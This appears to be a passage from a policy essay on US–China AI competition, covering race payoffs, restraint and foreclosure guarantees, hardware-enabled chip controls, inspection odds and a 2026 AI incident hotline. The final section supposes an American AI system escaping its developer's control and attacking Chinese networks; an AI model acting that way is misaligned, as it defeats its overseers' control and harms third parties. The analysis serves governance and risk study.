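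| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A country that does not race gets | 3 | 0 |
| A country that races gets | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better here by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If suppliers could lower the payoff from racing by more than 1, a country would prefer not to race as long as its rival held back. If they could lower it by more than 2, the country would prefer not to race whatever its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to show how the outcomes rank, but the calculation suggests that even moderate pressure could help two powers that trusted each other somewhat.

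Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Most of these states rely on American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. A boycott that slowed only the American project would also benefit China, unless China accepted the same inspections.

### Restraint and guarantees built into chips

The leader could reduce the motive for sabotage by promising not to exploit its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust such assurances, but *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that complete trust may be unnecessary. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would last. Modest reassurance might then be enough to make war seem the worse risk.

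Public promises are weak evidence because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible to threaten other states' survival. Delaney suggests, for example, training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and also to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

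Guarantees to rivals affect how they view promises to allies. If the United States promised to protect a frontier project abroad while keeping its intentions vague, a rival would see it protecting something the rival feared. The same promise would be less alarming if the project were open to inspection and the United States had accepted limits on how the project could be used.

Special hardware might help enforce such limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers AI chips fitted with a processor that can prove what the chips have been used for, or block forbidden uses. Each bloc could, for example, hold a licence key that allowed it to switch off much of the other's AI compute. According to the paper, states would probably use this veto mainly to bargain, and the arrangement would resemble a less explosive version of MAIM. But if only the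 great powers held the keys, their allies would still depend on them to use the veto well.

A leading state could also promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents. According to the paper, this would protect both nuclear powers and the states under their nuclear umbrellas. For instance, a credible Chinese promise of this kind would help preserve the American umbrella over Japan. But lagging states may prefer to demand a stable balance of power in AI early, because their bargaining position will weaken as the leader's economic and technological advantage grows.

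Two blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Other countries could then trust the device unless they thought the blocs were colluding. Inspectors would also take chips apart. If they tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and about a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. This would require cooperation that the United States and China have barely begun.

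### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the planned AI talks excluded chip export controls, so they would not address one of the main ways suppliers are involved.

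Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel, hold regular talks on AI, and sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, but they did not agree to slow down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said the United States led by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes". Announcing a large lead while refusing to slow down is close to the opposite of demonstrating restraint.

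In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also share methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

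The channel could help most with accidents. If an American AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. The channel would help less with covert sabotage, because a state that had corrupted a training run would deny it. Allies also have no announced role in the channel. If someone sabotaged an American project in Japan, Tokyo might have to rely on Washington's account of what Beijing had said when deciding whether the US-Japan security treaty applied.
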